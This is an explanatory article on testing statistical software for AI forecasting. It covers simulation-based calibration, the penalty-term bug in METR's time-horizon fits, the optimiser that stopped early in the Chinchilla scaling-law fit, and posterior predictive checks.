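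*Testing MCMC code, part 2*, a programmers' guide, calls Geweke's test the gold standard for testing Markov chain software. It also warns that a mathematically incorrect program can often get close to the right solution, so sensible output is weak evidence that the code is correct. Cook and colleagues note that Geweke's test requires changes to the fitting program, which may be impossible with commercial or closed software. The test can also be slower. In their simple example it took about four minutes, while their own test took one, because Geweke's method generated successive datasets so similar that the simulation took a long time to cover all the possibilities.

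People sometimes describe simulation-based calibration as a comparison of averages too. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022), for example, describes it as checking that the posteriors, averaged over simulated datasets, equal the prior. Modrák and colleagues show that this is a different condition from the one the ranks test. Suppose a program for the normal model gives a posterior with mean 0.61y and standard deviation 0.5. Its estimates are too extreme and its intervals are too narrow, but the two errors cancel, so the average posterior has the same mean and variance as the prior. The errors still show up in the ranks, because 26% of true values fall in the outer 10% of their posteriors.

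### Software that ignores the data

Suppose a bug prevents the program from reading the data, so it returns the prior every time. In the normal model, its draws and the true value then come from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the ranks are perfectly uniform and the program passes. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that neither their test nor Geweke's would find this error. If a forecast contained it, readers would mistake the author's prior beliefs for evidence.

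The ranks are uniform only because opposite errors cancel. When y is 2, the true value exceeds 79% of the program's draws on average, and when y is −2, it exceeds only 21%. A tester could plot the ranks for high and low values of y separately, but each plot would have fewer ranks and more random error.

Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking a quantity that depends on both the data and the parameter. Their usual choice is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data for a given parameter value. The tester calculates the log-likelihood for the true value and for each posterior draw, then ranks the true value's log-likelihood among those of the draws. The proof of uniformity still applies because it holds for any quantity calculated from θ and y.

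In the normal model, ranking values by log-likelihood means ranking them by how close they are to y. The true value differs from y only by the noise, which has a variance of 1. A draw from the prior is independent of y, so the difference between them has a variance of 3. The true value therefore fits the data better than such a draw about 70% of the time, when it should do so 50% of the time. This makes high ranks too common, which reveals the bug.

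Modrák and colleagues tried this on a similar model with two parameters. When the program ignored all the data, the log-likelihood revealed the problem after a handful of simulated datasets. When it ignored one observation out of three, about 20 datasets were enough. But when it ignored one out of 20, the log-likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 datasets, because the wrong posterior was very close to the right one. Ranking the likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed the error much faster, but a tester would have to suspect that observation first.

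Some errors show up sooner in other quantities than in the log-likelihood. In a case that Modrák and colleagues took from Stan's user forum, an exponent in a formula for converting numbers into ordered proportions was too small by one. This biased the estimates only slightly, and an informal check would probably have missed it. Ranking one of the parameters, or the prior density, revealed the error quickly, while ranking the log-likelihood took much longer. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking each parameter and the log-likelihood by default, plus a few quantities that matter for the particular model. Ranking too many quantities causes false alarms, since the ranks of some will look uneven by chance.

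### Calibration around the observed data

The standard test averages over all datasets that are plausible under the prior, but a forecaster has only one real dataset. A program may work well on most datasets and badly on those like hers, or the reverse. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to datasets like the one the forecaster has.

The tester fits the model to the real data and draws a "true" value from the posterior. She then simulates a new dataset from that value, fits the model to the real and new data together, and ranks the value among draws from the resulting posterior. The same proof applies, with the posterior from the real data in place of the prior.

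The tester needs to fit the real and new data together. If the tester draws values from the real data's posterior but fits only the new data with the original prior, even a correct program will usually fail the test. *Approximate posterior calibration* shows this with a normal model whose exact answer is known.

The program with the planted bug fails this version of the test too. The tester uses the faulty program for both fits, so the true value comes from a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.71. With two observations, the correct posterior variance is 1/3, but the program uses 1/3 as the standard deviation, so the outer 10% of its combined posterior starts 1.645/3 = 0.55 from the mean. The gap between the true value and that mean has a standard deviation of √2/3 = 0.47, so the true value falls in the outer 10% of ranks 24% of the time, whatever the real observation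 was.

Säilynoja and colleagues give an example in which the two versions of the test disagree. They wrote a model of 50 groups in two mathematically equivalent ways, and both passed 500 rounds of the standard test. Around one particular dataset, the first program worked and the second gave biased results. Around another, the first was clearly biased and the second had at most a slight problem. Both programs had the correct formulas, but the sampling routine sampled some posteriors poorly because of their shape, which counts here as a numerical failure.

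In a model of lynx and hare populations, by contrast, the standard test indicated a problem, but it came from unrealistic populations that the prior allowed. The program worked well around the historical data, and testing there was five times faster per dataset. A forecaster who needs to trust only one analysis can reasonably start by testing around the observed data, while someone who publishes software for others also needs the standard test.

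### Simulate and recover

These methods need a prior from which to draw true values. METR's fit has none, and neither do the ordinary regressions behind many other published trends. For such models, a tester can choose a true value, simulate many datasets from it and check that the estimates are close to that value on average. The tester should then repeat this with other true values.

Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 70% attempts ten tasks. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the share it completes, is 70% on average. A faulty program adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every dataset, so its average estimate is

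(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 66.7%.

A single dataset cannot reveal this error, because the estimate typically varies by 12 percentage points from one dataset to the next. The average over 1,000 datasets varies by only 0.4 points, so an error of 3.3 points is obvious. If the true success rate were 50%, the faulty estimate would also average 50%, and the test would miss the fault. The test would also detect almost nothing with 1,000 tasks per dataset, because two imaginary results would hardly change the estimate. Each simulated dataset should therefore be about as large as the real one, and some of the true values should be away from the middle. Such a test could have caught the penalty term in METR's program.

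The same bias would not be a bug in a Bayesian program, because it results from a prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian results are calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value. A tester therefore needs to know what kind of estimate the author intended before deciding that a program has failed.

The 2018 blog post goes further and says that recovering parameters from simulated data "literally checks nothing". A reader objected that the method catches many bugs in practice, even though it can't prove a program correct. The reader is right, at least about errors that move the estimates. *Bayesian Workflow* treats recovery of one true value and full simulation-based calibration as two ends of a spectrum, so a tester can start by recovering one value, which takes less computation.

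Modellers should also check that 95% confidence intervals contain the true value in about 95% of the simulated datasets. Many standard intervals reach that figure only with a lot of data, so a result of 92% may not indicate a bug. For maximum likelihood, Cook and colleagues also suggest checking that the slope of the likelihood is zero at the best-fitting values. If it isn't, the optimiser has probably stopped too early.

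### Cost and shared mistakes

Simulation-based calibration fits the model once for each simulated dataset, so if one fit takes a minute, 1,000 datasets take almost 17 hours on one processor. The fits are independent, so a cluster can run them in parallel, and Talts and colleagues needed at most a few hours for each of their examples. For large agent-based models, *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* calls the test infeasible with one common fitting method. A tester with less computing power can still catch serious errors with 20 datasets, as Cook and colleagues did.

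The test compares two programs, the simulator and the fitter, and a failure does not show which is wrong. Testers usually trust the simulator because it is easier to write. If both programs contain the same mistake, the ranks are uniform and the test passes. An author who misremembers a formula will probably write it the same way twice, so it helps if somebody else writes the simulator from the specification, without looking at the fitting code. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that even separate programmers may share an error.

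Simulation-based calibration also doesn't test whether the model is true. If a program fits a steady exponential trend to AI progress, every simulated dataset follows that kind of trend, so the program can pass even if the real growth rate is rising. To test that, the forecaster has to compare the model with real data, for example through posterior predictive checks.

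## METR's time horizons: a penalty term that should not have been there

Several of the forecasts above use METR's time horizons as an input. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". On 3 March 2026, METR removed a penalty term from its fitting program. The term had made the 50% horizons of the most capable AIs too long and those of the least capable too short.

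### From passes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks take a skilled human between one second and about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR times several people and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For the rest, it uses an expert's estimate.

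The program fits a logistic curve to each AI's passes and failures. If h is the AI's 50% horizon, t the human time for a task and β the slope of the curve, then

odds of success = (h/t)^β.

An AI with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 has even odds of succeeding on a 12-hour task. On a three-hour task, its odds are 4^0.8, or about 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance.

For each AI, the program should choose the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood,

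Σ w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted success rate on a task, S is the observed one and w is the task's weight. METR sets the weight to 1/√n for a task in a family of n tasks. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones, because an AI that can do one crossword puzzle can probably do the others.

Once the program has h and β, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate. Setting the odds to p/(1 − p) and solving for t gives

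horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.1 hours if its slope is 0.8, but 1.2 hours if it is 0.6. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, are close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an implied 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

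Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. As METR points out, an AI that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve.

METR computes the confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The program draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It repeats this many times, recalculating the weights and refitting the curve each time, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

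### The extra term

Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the program maximised

C × log-likelihood − β²,

with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty on steep curves. At the best-fitting slope, making the curve slightly flatter costs almost nothing in likelihood but immediately reduces β², so the program always settled on a slope that was too shallow.

Statisticians often add such penalties on purpose, which is called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data. METR's penalty was an implementation error because METR had intended to use plain maximum likelihood. A different penalty might have improved the fit. When METR pulled each AI's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero, predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as the pull became stronger. The best version gave every AI the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026),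 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a shared slope predicts better on 11 of 12 measures.

In its account of the correction, METR describes the penalty's effects but not how it got into the program or how anyone found it. The penalty may have been a forgotten default, since scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python routine, applies regularisation unless the user turns it off, according to its documentation. However, the routine's default value of C is 1, so even if METR used it, somebody probably chose the value of 10. They may have wanted a weak penalty to keep the fit stable, without expecting it to change the results. METR's program still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes it negligible. METR says it kept the term because that was simpler to fit into the existing code.

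### Why the error depended on the AI

The penalty applied to the slope but not to the horizon, so the program could still move the curve left or right. As a result, the fitted curve always predicted the same weighted number of successes as the AI had achieved. For a strong AI, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on them. To keep the total the same, the curve has to predict more successes on the longest tasks, which moves the 50% point to the right. For a weak AI, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve predicts more successes on them, so the 50% point moves to the left to compensate.

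The next table shows the size of the effect in an invented suite with nine task lengths, from one second to 18 hours, each four times the one before. Every AI has a true slope of 0.8, and its observed success rates lie exactly on its true curve. The penalty is assumed to flatten every slope to 0.7.

| True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
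| 1.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| 4.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 45 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 1 hour | 63 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| 12 hours | 14.1 hours | 2.12 hours | 1.95 hours |
| 24 hours | 30 hours | 4.24 hours | 4.14 hours |

The pattern matches METR's description of the real error. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs, lowered those of weak ones and hardly affected those in between. It lowered the 80% horizons of almost all AIs, especially earlier ones. For the strongest AIs, flattening the curve lowers the 80% horizon, but the whole curve also moves to the right, which raises it by nearly as much.

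The table also shows why the error grew without any change to the code. When Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, the best AIs had 50% horizons of around 50 minutes. If the penalty was already in the program, it would have raised such a horizon by only a few per cent. A year later, the best AI had a horizon of about 12 hours, close to the upper limit of the task suite, which had no tasks over 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that only 19 of the suite's tasks took humans more than eight hours. With so few results beyond the horizon to constrain the curve, the penalty also had more influence on the slope.

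### Small beside the confidence interval

Correcting the mistake reduced recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore at most about 15 hours, well within the corrected 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Some reasonable choices about the data change the estimates more. About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI could have seen them in training. When METR left them out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

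The bootstrap could not reveal the penalty, because every refit included it. The interval reflects uncertainty about which tasks were in the suite, so a better suite would narrow the interval without removing the bug. The bug also shifted the estimated time horizons of all the strongest AIs in the same direction, so averaging over several of them would not have reduced the error.

For forecasting, the doubling time usually matters more than the horizon of any one AI. METR's account of the correction does not give the effect on the doubling time, but the table allows a rough estimate. Going from 1.5 seconds to 12 hours takes 14.8 doublings. The penalised fit stretches this range to 15.3 doublings, which makes the doubling time about 3% too short. A true doubling time of seven months would come out as 6.8 months. The effect on recent trends is slightly larger. Between one hour and 12 hours,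 the fit overstates the number of doublings by about 5%, so a true doubling time of four months would come out as 3.8 months.

That is small compared with other uncertainties. Kwa and colleagues extended their seven-month trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got dates from late 2028 to early 2031. A 3% error in the doubling time would move those dates by less than two months. Other changes in the analysis also have fairly little effect on long-run doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human task times were calculated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even when individual horizons changed much more.

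### What a simulated test would have shown

METR could have found the penalty with a single fit. A tester can choose a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8, calculate the exact success rate these imply for every task, and give the program those rates instead of real results. This works because the log-likelihood accepts any success rate between 0 and 1. Maximum likelihood should return 12 hours and 0.8, apart from a tiny optimiser error. In the invented suite, a program with the penalty returns 14.1 hours and 0.7.

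A test with simulated passes and failures is more realistic but needs many datasets. Judging by the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the logarithm of a 12-hour horizon has a standard error of about 0.64. An error of 18% changes the logarithm by 0.16, which is only slightly more than the random error in the average of 20 datasets. With 1,000 datasets, the change is eight times the random error. Using that many would have added little computation for METR, which says that reproducing the original analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

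As in the earlier example, a true value in the middle can hide the bug. If the true horizon in the invented suite were 4.3 minutes, the tester would notice the bug only by also checking the slope or the 80% horizon.

Another quick test is to multiply all the weights by ten. This does not change a maximum-likelihood estimate, because it multiplies the log-likelihood by ten and leaves the peak in the same place. In the faulty program, it would have weakened the penalty and changed every horizon. Switching from natural to base-2 logarithms would also have changed the results, because it makes every slope about 30% smaller.

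Because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the weights, the mistake is also hard to reproduce from the published formula. With 228 tasks in 79 families, weights of 1/√n add up to between 79 and 134. If the program had used those weights directly, a penalty with C at 10 would have raised the 12-hour horizon in the invented suite by only about 1%. The actual effect was up to 20%, which suggests that the program first scaled the weights down. METR's formula allows this because it gives the quantity to be maximised only up to a constant factor. But a programmer who used the weights as written would have concluded that the penalty was harmless.

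### How the error reached forecasts

An upstream error of this kind is easy to trace through a simple extrapolation. If the starting horizon is too long by a factor f and the doubling time is D, the forecast arrives too early by

D × log₂ f.

If a correction lowers a horizon by 20%, the original was 25% too long, or about a third of a doubling ahead. With a doubling time of four months, a forecast that starts from the original horizon is 1.3 months too early. If the forecaster also estimates the doubling time from the faulty horizons and gets 3.8 months instead of 4, the error grows by another two months over ten doublings.

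Forecasts based on 80% horizons could be wrong in the other direction. If the penalty had lowered the 15-minute starting horizon in the *AI 2027* model by as much as in the one-hour row of the table, the correct starting point would have been about 18 minutes. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the penalty would have made the forecast about 1.3 months too late, offsetting a small part of the nine-month error from the interpolation bug.

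Secondary sources can pass on the same error. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its values directly from METR's analysis. To find the bug, an outsider would have had to refit the curves from the raw data, which METR publishes along with its analysis code. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit would have given noticeably shorter 50% horizons for the strongest AIs, and the outsider could then have looked for the reason.

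Cotra, whose biological anchors model was discussed earlier, now works at METR and published her revised forecast two days after the correction. In January 2026, she had expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. After seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised this to more than 100 hours. That is more than two doublings, so starting from 15 hours instead of 12 would have made little difference. Part of her argument was that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, a count that does not depend on the fitted curve or the penalty.

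In more complex models, other inputs matter far more. METR notes that the AI Futures Model's arrival date for an Automated Coder can range from 2028 to 2050 depending on how quickly doublings become easier, a parameter on which there is little data.

### Longer tasks

METR also changed its measurements for reasons unrelated to the bug. When it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 AIs it had already measured, and most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. A forecaster who combines horizons from different dates may be mixing two task suites as well as fits with and without the penalty. Recording the date and version of each horizon lets the forecaster separate these values later.

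METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated by February. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and has warned since then that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update METR released in November 2026, which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that AIs did worse on tasks that require judgement. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, the AIs produced none that its staff considered useful.

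Longer tasks make the fitted horizons less sensitive to mistakes like the penalty. Adding tasks of 73 and 291 hours to the invented suite would reduce the error in the 12-hour horizon from 18% to 4%, although the error would grow again as AIs' horizons approached the length of the longest new tasks.

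## The Chinchilla scaling law: an optimiser that stopped too early

METR's penalty term changed the quantity that the program maximised. In 2022, a program at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, optimised the right quantity but stopped before reaching the best parameter values. Hoffmann and colleagues used the program's results in a paper that many AI developers and forecasters have relied on.

### From computing power to expected performance

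Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on α and β.

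Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A forecaster who knows how many operations will be available can therefore find the N and D that give the lowest loss, and predict that loss. The best N is proportional to the number of operations raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β).

The paper also estimated the best N and D in two other ways. The first finds the lowest loss that any training run reached for each amount of computing power. The second trains models of several sizes with the same amount of computing power, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the size at the parabola's lowest point. Forecasters tend to prefer the formula because it predicts the loss for any combination of N and D, not only the best one.

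### Data rebuilt from a figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to repeat the fit without the original data. They rebuilt it from a figure in the original paper. The figure's file stored each point's exact position, which gave the model's size and the computing power used to train it, and its exact colour, which gave the model's loss. They left out five models with unusually high losses and very little training text for their size, and fitted the formula to the remaining 240.

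| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The three methods in the original paper disagreed, which was a warning sign. For the compute budget of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, the first two gave optimal sizes of 67 and 63 billion parameters, while the third, the formula, gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curve in the data that the formula could not fit. This explanation was plausible, so the disagreement gave them little reason to suspect the optimiser.

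The published formula also fitted the rebuilt data poorly. Its residuals, the differences between predicted and observed losses, were not centred on zero, and the refitted formula's predictions were closer to the observed losses for 90% of the models.

The third sign was the 80% interval for a, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 50 times as wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, so the narrower interval would have needed 50² times as many runs, or about 600,000. (They print the multiplication as 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000, but the conclusion is the same.) The published parameters give an a of 0.4565, which is outside the original interval.

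### How an average stopped the optimiser

After the replication appeared, the original authors confirmed that the optimiser had stopped too early because their program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. Dividing the total by 400 does not move its lowest point, so both versions have the same correct answer. But an optimiser usually stops when the slope or the latest improvement falls below a fixed threshold, and dividing by 400 makes both 400 times smaller.

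The default threshold for the slope is 0.00001 in SciPy's `minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')`, a Python routine that researchers often use for such fits. Suppose only one exponent, x, is unknown, its best value is 0.37, and the total error over 400 runs is 0.02 × (x − 0.37)².

| | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.04 × (x − 0.37) | 0.0001 × (x − 0.37) |
| Slope at x = 0.30 | −0.0028 | −0.000007 |
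| Values at which the optimiser may stop | 0.36975 to 0.37025 | 0.27 to 0.47 |

If the optimiser starts at 0.30, it continues with the total but stops immediately with the average.

SciPy also stops when the latest improvement, divided by the loss or by 1, whichever is larger, falls below a threshold. If it always divided by the loss, averaging would make no difference. But when the loss is below 1, SciPy divides by 1 and the threshold is again fixed. The losses in this fit were tiny because Hoffmann and colleagues used an error measure in which a 1% miss counts for only about 0.00001.

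Early stopping explains the narrow interval too. Hoffmann and colleagues used a bootstrap, as METR does, but each refit stopped close to where it started, so the estimates hardly differed. The replicators later made the same mistake deliberately on the rebuilt data and recovered the published formula, which is good evidence that the diagnosis is right and the rebuilt data are accurate.

This was a numerical failure, since the formula was right and a stricter threshold would have solved the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues sensibly started the optimiser from 4,500 different points and kept the best result. That helps when some runs get stuck in a poor local minimum, but not when the stopping rule ends every run too soon. A better test is to multiply the loss by 1,000 and fit again, which should leave the parameters unchanged.

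Starting from an earlier answer can also be misleading. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) started an optimiser at the published parameters and got almost the same formula back, even though a search from many starting points found a better one.

### 70 tokens per parameter or 20

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the published formula gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens of training text per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, and the refit gives about 20. The ratio varies with the compute budget. The next table applies the formula to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

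| Parameter values | Best model size | Best amount of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

DeepMind tested its findings by training a model called Chinchilla on this budget. The error did not affect Chinchilla, because DeepMind chose a size close to the first two methods' estimates of the optimum. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. That is 20 tokens per parameter, almost the same as the optimal ratio from the refit.

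If the refit is right, a developer who followed the faulty formula and trained the 40-billion-parameter model would have wasted only about 11% of the computing power, because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point. The error matters more to forecasters, who extend the formula to much larger budgets.

### A rounded exponent

The paper printed β as 0.28, though the unrounded value of 0.2849 survived in comments in its source file. The difference looks negligible, but β is the exponent of a very large number. For 100 billion tokens,

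(10¹¹)^0.0049 = 1.13,

so anyone who uses the printed value makes the term B/D^β about 13% too large. With three decimal places, the rounding error in this term would have been at most 1.3%.

Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit that Besiroglu and colleagues first noticed. The log-likelihood of the rebuilt data is 562 with the printed parameters, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit. Undoing the rounding closes almost 90% of the gap between the printed parameters and the refit, without any correction to the optimiser. Somebody who found the rounding first might have stopped looking, but the remaining gap of 42 is far too large to be chance.

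The rounding did not affect DeepMind's own program, but it causes a numerical failure in any program that uses the printed value.

### Checks on the replication

The Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* reported that Besiroglu and colleagues had misplaced some labels on the figure's vertical axis in their replication, which made model sizes wrong by about 10%. The blogger had assumed that a dashed line beside the "40B" label marked exactly 40 billion parameters, but after the replicators replied, found from another part of the figure that it marked 39.554 billion. On a logarithmic axis, a small error in a reference point can stretch the whole scale, and this one is enough to produce the 10% difference.

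The replicators' axis positions are evenly spaced and also put the line at 39.55 billion, so their extraction was probably right. The blog post still lists "corrected" positions, but using them makes little difference to the fit. A falls from 482 to 370, which is within the margin of error, and β stays at 0.37.

Model sizes in the original paper are also ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their published dimensions. Every result differed from the reported size, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. The compute-optimal ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used. But they ran Epoch AI's fitting code, so this does not independently confirm that the code is correct.

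### Bias in the second method

The refit gives an a of 0.51, close to the 0.50 and 0.49 from the paper's other two methods. This agreement supports the refit, because the other two methods don't use the optimiser that stopped too early. But all three methods use the same kind of training data, and the agreement is weaker evidence if the methods themselves are flawed.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that the parabola method gives wrong answers even on simulated data with no noise. If α and β differ, the true curve is not quite a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is slightly off. This makes every recommended size wrong by the same factor, whatever the budget, so the exponent is still correct.

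With the published Chinchilla exponents and model sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best one, the recommended amount of text is about 5% too low. That error is much too small to explain the gap between 70 and 20. Czech and colleagues give the error as 4.1%, but that is the percentage change in the logarithm of the formula's constant.

The method can do worse on real data. For Meta's language model Llama 3, it gave an optimal amount of training text about 60% larger than a direct fit of the formula did. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the larger amount would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million. The parabola alone accounts for little of this waste. In a simulation based on Llama 3, bias from the method wasted only 0.2% of the budget, and removing badly placed data points brought the two methods into close agreement.

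Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the formula directly and searching over only the exponents α and β, because an ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B for any given pair. A reviewer can try a fine grid of both exponents to check whether the optimiser found the lowest point.

### Other fits may have the same problem

Many published fits are hard to check. Of the 51 papers on scaling laws that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 provided analysis code. An error like DeepMind's could go unnoticed in the papers without code, because a formula and a list of parameters do not show when the optimiser stopped.

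Some papers do report such details. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) marks fitted values that the optimiser left at their random starting points, so readers know not to treat them as estimates from the data.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measures how far standard fits are from the best possible one. The program divides the range of parameter values into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the error in each. It discards any box that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far and divides the rest further. On four published datasets, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data, the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum.

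Part of that gap may come from the same mistake. Mlodozeniec and Frei define the loss as an average and run SciPy with its default thresholds, the combination that stopped DeepMind's optimiser early. They do not test how much summing the loss instead, or using a stricter threshold, would help.

Some uncertainty would remain even if the optimiser worked perfectly. In one simulated example, two formulas fitted the data almost equally well, with errors within 1% of the minimum, but differed by a factor of 75 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. They diverged only when extended to 300 times the largest training budget. A forecaster who uses only one set of parameters hides this disagreement.

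### Ten years' difference in a timelines model

Later studies used the faulty parameters, just as others used METR's horizons. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that used them to examine running costs, carbon emissions and the supply of training text, along with some of Epoch AI's own research. One example of that research is the Direct Approach, a model that forecasts when AI will transform the economy. It estimates how much computing power an AI would need to write scientific text that human judges could hardly distinguish from a scientist's. The closer the loss is to E, the more text a judge needs to tell the AI's writing from the scientist's.

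In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reran a version of this model with the refitted parameters.

| Result | Published parameters | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2054 | 2044 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Median computing power needed | 10³⁶ operations | 10³⁴ operations |

A hand calculation suggests that most of the difference comes from early stopping rather than rounding. According to the formula, bringing the loss within 0.01 of E requires about 6 × 10³² operations with the rounded parameters. Using the unrounded parameters halves that to about 3 × 10³², and using the refit, which completes the optimisation, cuts it by another factor of about 100, to 3 × 10³⁰.

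The ten-year shift is only a rough guide to the effect on Epoch AI's forecast. Convergence Analysis used a Python notebook whose results did not match the interactive version, which had a median of 2033 even with the published parameters. The rerun may also contain a transcription error. Its table gives β a standard error of 0.05 without the five outliers and 0.02 with them, while Besiroglu and colleagues give these values the other way round. If the table's values went into the notebook, the simulation drew β from the wrong range.

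Epoch AI has posted no official correction of the forecast on the model's page, which still lists β as 0.28 and shows no update since March 2024. The page also gives A as 306 instead of 406. If the program uses 306, it underestimates the computing power needed by more than half, which partly offsets the other errors. The 306 may only be a typo on the page, since Convergence Analysis lists the original value as 406.

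## Posterior predictive checks: when several forecasts fit the same data

The Chinchilla formula's predictions did not match the data it was fitted to, which was one sign of a problem. A posterior predictive check tests for this kind of mismatch in a Bayesian model by comparing the real data with datasets simulated from the fitted model. Simulation-based calibration instead fits the program to invented datasets.

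### The procedure

The tester draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each draw and calculates a chosen statistic, T, for every simulated dataset. She then sees where the real value of T falls among the simulated ones. The posterior predictive p-value is

p = Pr(T(ỹ) ≥ T(y) | y),

where y is the real dataset and ỹ a simulated one. If p is close to 0 or 1, the model rarely produces data that resemble the real data in the respect that T measures.

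Suppose an AI agent completes nine of ten short tasks and three of ten long ones. An analyst fits a model in which every task has the same success rate, with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible.

| Statistic | Real value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks completed | 12 | 55% |
| Short tasks completed minus long tasks completed | 6 | 0.5% |

The total looks fine, but the model almost never produces such a large difference between short and long tasks. The check does not show why. The analyst may have wrongly assumed that length makes no difference, or meant to include its effect and made a coding mistake.

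### Using the data twice

Because the posterior follows the data, the p-value for the total in this example is never below 50%, however many tasks the agent completes. The total could therefore hardly have failed the check. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) explains that even when the model is true, posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1. Critics blame this on using the data twice, once to fit the model and again to judge it. The p-values are conservative, meaning they are seldom extreme, so the check can pass a wrong model.

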